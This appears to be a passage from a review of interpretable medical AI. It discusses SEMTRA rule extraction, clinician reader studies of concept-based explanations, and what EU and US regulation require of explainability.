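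The main test used photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The rules agreed with the original classifier on only 38.3% of the images for which they gave an answer.

| Method | Images answered (%) | Accuracy when answering (%) | Accuracy over all images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 100 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| SEMTRA rules | 86.4 | 40.7 | 35.2 |
| Decision tree | 100 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| Learner that adds one rule at a time | 26.2 | 63.3 | 16.6 |

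The rules skipped 13.6% of the images and still did no better than a decision tree that classified every image, even though being able to skip hard cases should raise accuracy on the rest. The new way of choosing thresholds didn't help either. With a standard method based only on how mixed the classes are, the rules covered slightly more images, matched the classifier more often (45.6%) and were more accurate overall (39.3%).

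Most of the lost accuracy, which Radiuk and colleagues call an "audit tax", must come from steps after the attributes are predicted, such as keeping only 15 of them and cutting them into ranges. In their own comparison, a concept bottleneck on the same frozen features, with the same average error in the attributes, classified 72.3% of images correctly. This contradicts their explanation, which is that the network's features don't separate the animals clearly.

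The printed rules are readable enough to reveal other problems. The rule for zebras requires an animal that isn't small, doesn't hunt, doesn't live in water, is associated with the jungle and is slightly yellow. It doesn't mention stripes, although stripes are among the selected attributes. In a worked example, a zebra photograph has translated values of 0.26 for jungle and 0.09 for yellow, but the rule requires at least 0.40 and 0.15 respectively, so it shouldn't apply. Another example uses a rule with a confidence of 0.208, although the published settings require at least 0.84.

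The attribute labels are also less detailed than clinical measurements. Every image of a species has the same values, so the regression can't learn how one zebra differs from another. These shared values build the class echo problem into the training data. A separate test shows that the translation does more than repeat its training classes. The team fitted it to 40 species and used the translated attributes to identify ten others. Accuracy averaged 48.4% across the ten, compared with 10% for guessing, but was zero for bats.

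The only other data were synthetic, so SEMTRA has had no clinical test. Its test on unseen species would adapt well to medicine. A team could leave out patients with dilated cardiomyopathy when fitting a translation, then compare those patients' translated ejection fractions with the measured ones. A translation that had only learned to repeat the other diagnoses would do badly.

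## What readable features do for clinicians and regulators

Researchers who make medical networks readable usually promise at least one of five benefits: that clinicians will trust the network, catch its errors, correct it at the bedside, or use it to discover new biomarkers, or that hospitals will comply with the law more easily. Jin and colleagues add that readable models help developers find bugs and bias. Few studies test these claims on the people who are supposed to benefit. Of the 387 studies covered by a 2026 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, only 17 evaluated their explanations rather than just displaying them.

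The transition-matrix study is typical. Barmak and colleagues define "understandable" by how well healthcare professionals can comprehend the model's decisions, but they assess it only with Cohen's kappa. No clinician used the translated variables to make a decision, so the study doesn't show whether anyone understood them.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

A clinician who sees an explanation usually sees the network's diagnosis too, and the diagnosis alone can change her mind. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 800 assessments of 192 people before and after reviewing a model's output. Their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. In 102 assessments the clinician was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 24 of these the clinician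 switched to the model's answer.

To measure what an explanation adds, a study has to compare advice that includes the explanation with the same kind of advice given alone. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, using a model that detects named characteristics of a skin lesion, such as white lines or black dots near the edge. The model diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma characteristics, so it is a concept bottleneck with a fixed rule. Clinicians diagnosed lesions without help, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis, the characteristics and their locations.

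The same group repeated the comparison with a newer model and eye tracking in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) ran a three-stage study of how clinicians estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The study's explanations were parts of earlier images that resembled the new one, without named findings.

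| | Clinicians | Measure | No AI | Advice alone | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 | Balanced accuracy (%) | 66.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 | Balanced accuracy (%) | – | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 | Mean error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |

In the two studies that included a stage without AI, the AI's advice produced most of the improvement. The explanations added 0.9 points for melanoma (p = 0.34) and reduced the error in fetal age estimates by 1.4 days (p = 0.6), but either change could be due to chance. The fetal age estimates also remained less accurate than the model's own, which were off by 9.4 days on average.

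The 2025 melanoma study found a significant gain of 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.013). Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so the gain is less than half an image per person. They saw the same images in both stages, always with the advice alone first. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors seldom recognize medical images they have seen before, but practice with the task could still have improved results in the second stage. Randomizing the order of the stages would have controlled for this.

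The newer model also differs from the old one in having separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics, so the characteristics on the screen don't determine the diagnosis. ShifaMind has the same weakness. Among the three studies, the only significant gain from adding explanations therefore came from explanations that don't describe how the model reached its answer. If the gain is real, the display probably helped by drawing attention to a relevant part of the lesion, and a good checklist might do the same.

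It is still unclear which clinicians benefit from explanations. In the 2024 study, clinicians more experienced in dermoscopy gained slightly more from them (correlation 0.2), while the 2025 study found no relationship between benefit and years of practice. By contrast, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most. Individual reactions can also vary widely. In the ultrasound study, explanations raised one participant's agreement with the model from 49% to 98% and lowered another's from 97% to 69%.

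### When the advice is wrong

Readable findings should help clinicians catch errors. If a model diagnoses melanoma because of white lines that aren't there, a dermatologist can look at the lesion and reject the diagnosis. But a diagnosis can be correct even when a finding is wrong. *ReCAP* (2026) tested methods that select a short sequence of concepts to support each diagnosis. With the strongest earlier method, an average of 27% of correct diagnoses across five datasets were based on at least one wrong concept, so a clinician who rejected every diagnosis with a wrong finding would reject many correct ones.

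In 2024, Chanda and colleagues measured how often clinicians agreed with the model when it was wrong. Agreement was 63.0% with the model's advice alone and 67.9% with explanations added. The 95% interval for the change is −1.2 to +10.9 percentage points, so the explanations may have done no harm, but a large protective effect is unlikely.

Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested concept scores more directly in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*. Six radiologists judged 36 lung nodules on CT with a model set to be wrong in half the cases. For 12 nodules, they saw only the predicted malignancy. For another 12, they also saw scores for features such as roundness and spiculation, and for the remaining 12, they saw example images of each feature as well.

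The radiologists did best with scores and examples together when the model was right, but when it was wrong, this combination made them less accurate, while scores alone made little difference. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise as the explanations became more detailed. Each format had only six wrong predictions, all on different nodules, so a few difficult cases could have produced this pattern. The radiologists also saw only one slice of each scan, which may have made them rely on the model more than they would at work.

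Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions on purpose. Of these, two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The review also describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical features, did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers made these explanations by hand, so errors by an explanation method can't account for the result.

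Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on concepts or examples more promising than heat maps, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. They group the study by Gallée and colleagues with studies of heat maps and similar methods, although it tested concept scores and example images. The strongest study they cite in favor of examples had 118 participants, who were not medical experts.

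*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. In Ud Din's review, the two studies that found a safety benefit both changed how clinicians used the explanation. One showed them evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases. Concept scores would suit the first approach, because a display could list the findings against melanoma next to those for it. The two studies had only 10 and 16 participants, so larger ones need to confirm the benefit.

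The effects of a model's predictions and its explanations also need to be separated when clinicians become less accurate after seeing both. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions with explanations. The explanations did not prevent this drop, but because it includes the effect of the biased predictions, it is not evidence that the explanations reduced accuracy further.

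### Trust and confidence

Explanations raise clinicians' trust more reliably than they raise accuracy. In the 2024 melanoma study, they increased clinicians' trust in the model by 17.5% and confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, compared with the model's advice alone. The results give little sign that the extra trust went mainly to correct predictions, where it would be useful. Clinicians trusted the model's uncertain predictions about as much as its certain ones (6.96 and 6.95 on the study's scale), even though the display indicated how certain the model was.

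Clinicians' trust in the model also depended very little on whether it had found the same characteristics they had. Among lesions where the clinician and the model agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between trust and the overlap in characteristics was only 0.087. Clinicians who checked the explanations carefully should have trusted the model noticeably less when its explanation differed from their own reasoning.

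Nicolson and colleagues found that explanations slightly raised clinicians' confidence in their own estimates but had no significant effect on trust. After the study, participants' comfort with the idea of using such a model in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5. Some found the image comparisons confusing or unlike their own way of working.

In a survey of 33 physicians (Wagner and Schlippe, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 2026), 88% agreed that AI should explain its diagnoses, and half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Physicians' demand for explanations is therefore poor evidence that explanations make care safer. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) similarly objects to evaluations that treat satisfaction as trust, and argues that clinical trust requires explanations faithful to the model.

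### Correcting findings, judging names and discovering biomarkers

The evidence for bedside correction still comes mainly from simulations like the one by Koh and colleagues. In the melanoma and lung nodule studies, clinicians could see the model's findings but could not edit them to get a new prediction. A proper test would have clinicians enter their own corrections, including mistaken ones, under normal time pressure.

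The melanoma data suggest that such corrections would vary a lot from one clinician to the next. Chanda and colleagues compared the characteristics that different clinicians chose for the same lesion, using the Dice coefficient:

D = 2 × (characteristics in both lists) / (total length of the two lists)

If two dermatologists each choose two characteristics and have one in common, D is 2/4 = 0.5. D averaged only 0.28 between clinicians and 0.27 between clinicians and the model, so the model agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This is a good result for the model, but the low agreement between clinicians also means that the "true" value of a concept can depend on who enters it.

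In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a modified concept bottleneck in practice, using concepts that describe anatomical landmarks and image quality. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged these explanations useful in about 75% of cases. A sonographer who learns that a landmark is missing can take another image, which may be more practical than editing a score. But usefulness ratings don't measure how much the explanations improved the scans.

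Clinicians have judged the names of learned features even less often. In the intensive care study by Yeo and colleagues, clinicians rated only how plausible the labels were. Ud Din and colleagues report that five gastroenterologists in another study preferred concept-based explanations to heat maps. Preference is a reason to develop a display further, but it can't show that the names are right.

Readable features may help researchers discover biomarkers, a use that doesn't require clinicians to read explanations at the bedside. The best evidence for this benefit is the search for disease markers by Holland and colleagues. The approach is promising, but researchers still have to show that acting on such a marker helps patients. Ud Din and colleagues found no measurements of patient outcomes in the studies they reviewed.

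### False reassurance about individual patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explainability methods can't justify confidence in a prediction about an individual patient. They recommend thoroughly validating the model instead, on data from the hospital that developed it and from elsewhere.

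Clinicians have to fill in part of the explanation themselves, and their own knowledge can make it look better than it is. Chanda and colleagues give an example from dermatology. A heat map highlights the lower left of a lesion, and the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there. She assumes that the model used this feature, but the model may have reacted to a ruler or a surgical mark in the same area.

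Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make a related case in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* against explanations that researchers add to a finished model. They argue that such explanations give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

Named features partly address this objection, because "white lines" is much more specific than a highlighted area. But a concept score can leak information about the outcome, and a translated measurement may only repeat the diagnosis. In both cases, the clinician reads a familiar name and again assumes that it describes what the model used.

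Chanda and colleagues reply to Ghassemi that validation is important but that clinicians also need a basis for justified trust. They have a point, because even if validation shows that a model is wrong for 10% of patients, a doctor still needs to know whether her patient is one of them. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) argues more modestly that explanations need not be exhaustive, only good enough for doctors and patients to understand what a result means in practice, with stricter standards where the risks are higher.

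On current evidence, Ghassemi and colleagues have the stronger argument about individual patients. Their critics are right about what doctors need, but the reader studies don't show that explanations reliably identify wrong predictions. Readable features have a better record with developers, who can use them to find a placeholder date or a reversed label and then confirm the problem with a separate test.

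### Models that are readable from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that hospitals and courts should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be a readable version of the model, so nobody would need the black box. If it doesn't match perfectly, it must be wrong for some patients, and the user can't tell which ones. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate. Her objection applies especially to data in tables with meaningful columns.

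Defenders of black-box models usually argue that they perform better on images and other complex data. Babic and colleagues suggest this may be one reason many AI devices cleared or approved in the US by 2021 used black-box models.

The 2024 melanoma model, which diagnoses from named characteristics, had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network, so readability did not reduce accuracy in that comparison. However, the model could learn only from images that dermatologists had annotated, which limited how well it worked on new images. In 2025, the team added a separate diagnosis output so that the model could also learn from images without annotations, but this removed the direct link between the characteristics and the diagnosis.

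A readable design doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. A concept bottleneck nominally meets Rudin's demand for inherently interpretable models, but its concept scores can still carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Rudin's argument is strongest for short rules and scoring systems that use values a clinician can measure independently, such as age or blood pressure. For scans and ECGs, a developer also has to show that the network measures each named finding correctly.

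### What European law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) describes the Act more broadly than its text supports, stating that it will require any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users.

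The instructions must cover matters such as the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The Act therefore doesn't prescribe concept scores or any other readable internal feature.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The reader studies are relevant because an explanation that raises confidence in wrong predictions could make this oversight harder.

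Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to uses listed in Annex III, including emergency patient triage and eligibility for public healthcare. A diagnostic device that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not covered. Where the right applies, a hospital must explain its decision but does not have to explain what each number inside the network means.

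Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the current consolidated text for their deadlines.

Papers also overstate what the GDPR requires. Chanda and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it requires all decisions based on algorithms to be interpretable by their users. The GDPR's provisions on the logic behind a decision mainly concern decisions made solely by automated means, so they usually don't apply when a dermatologist considers a model's advice and then makes her own diagnosis.

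### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning in June 2024. The regulators ask manufacturers to clearly communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, as well as the model's logic when it is available, to the people who need this information. The principles are not binding and don't require manufacturers to make a network's internal features readable.

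Readability can affect whether software that supports clinical decisions is regulated as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images or signals such as ECGs, however readable its features are. A tool that makes recommendations from health records might qualify if it meets the other conditions, so using clear rules based on chart variables could give it a legal advantage.
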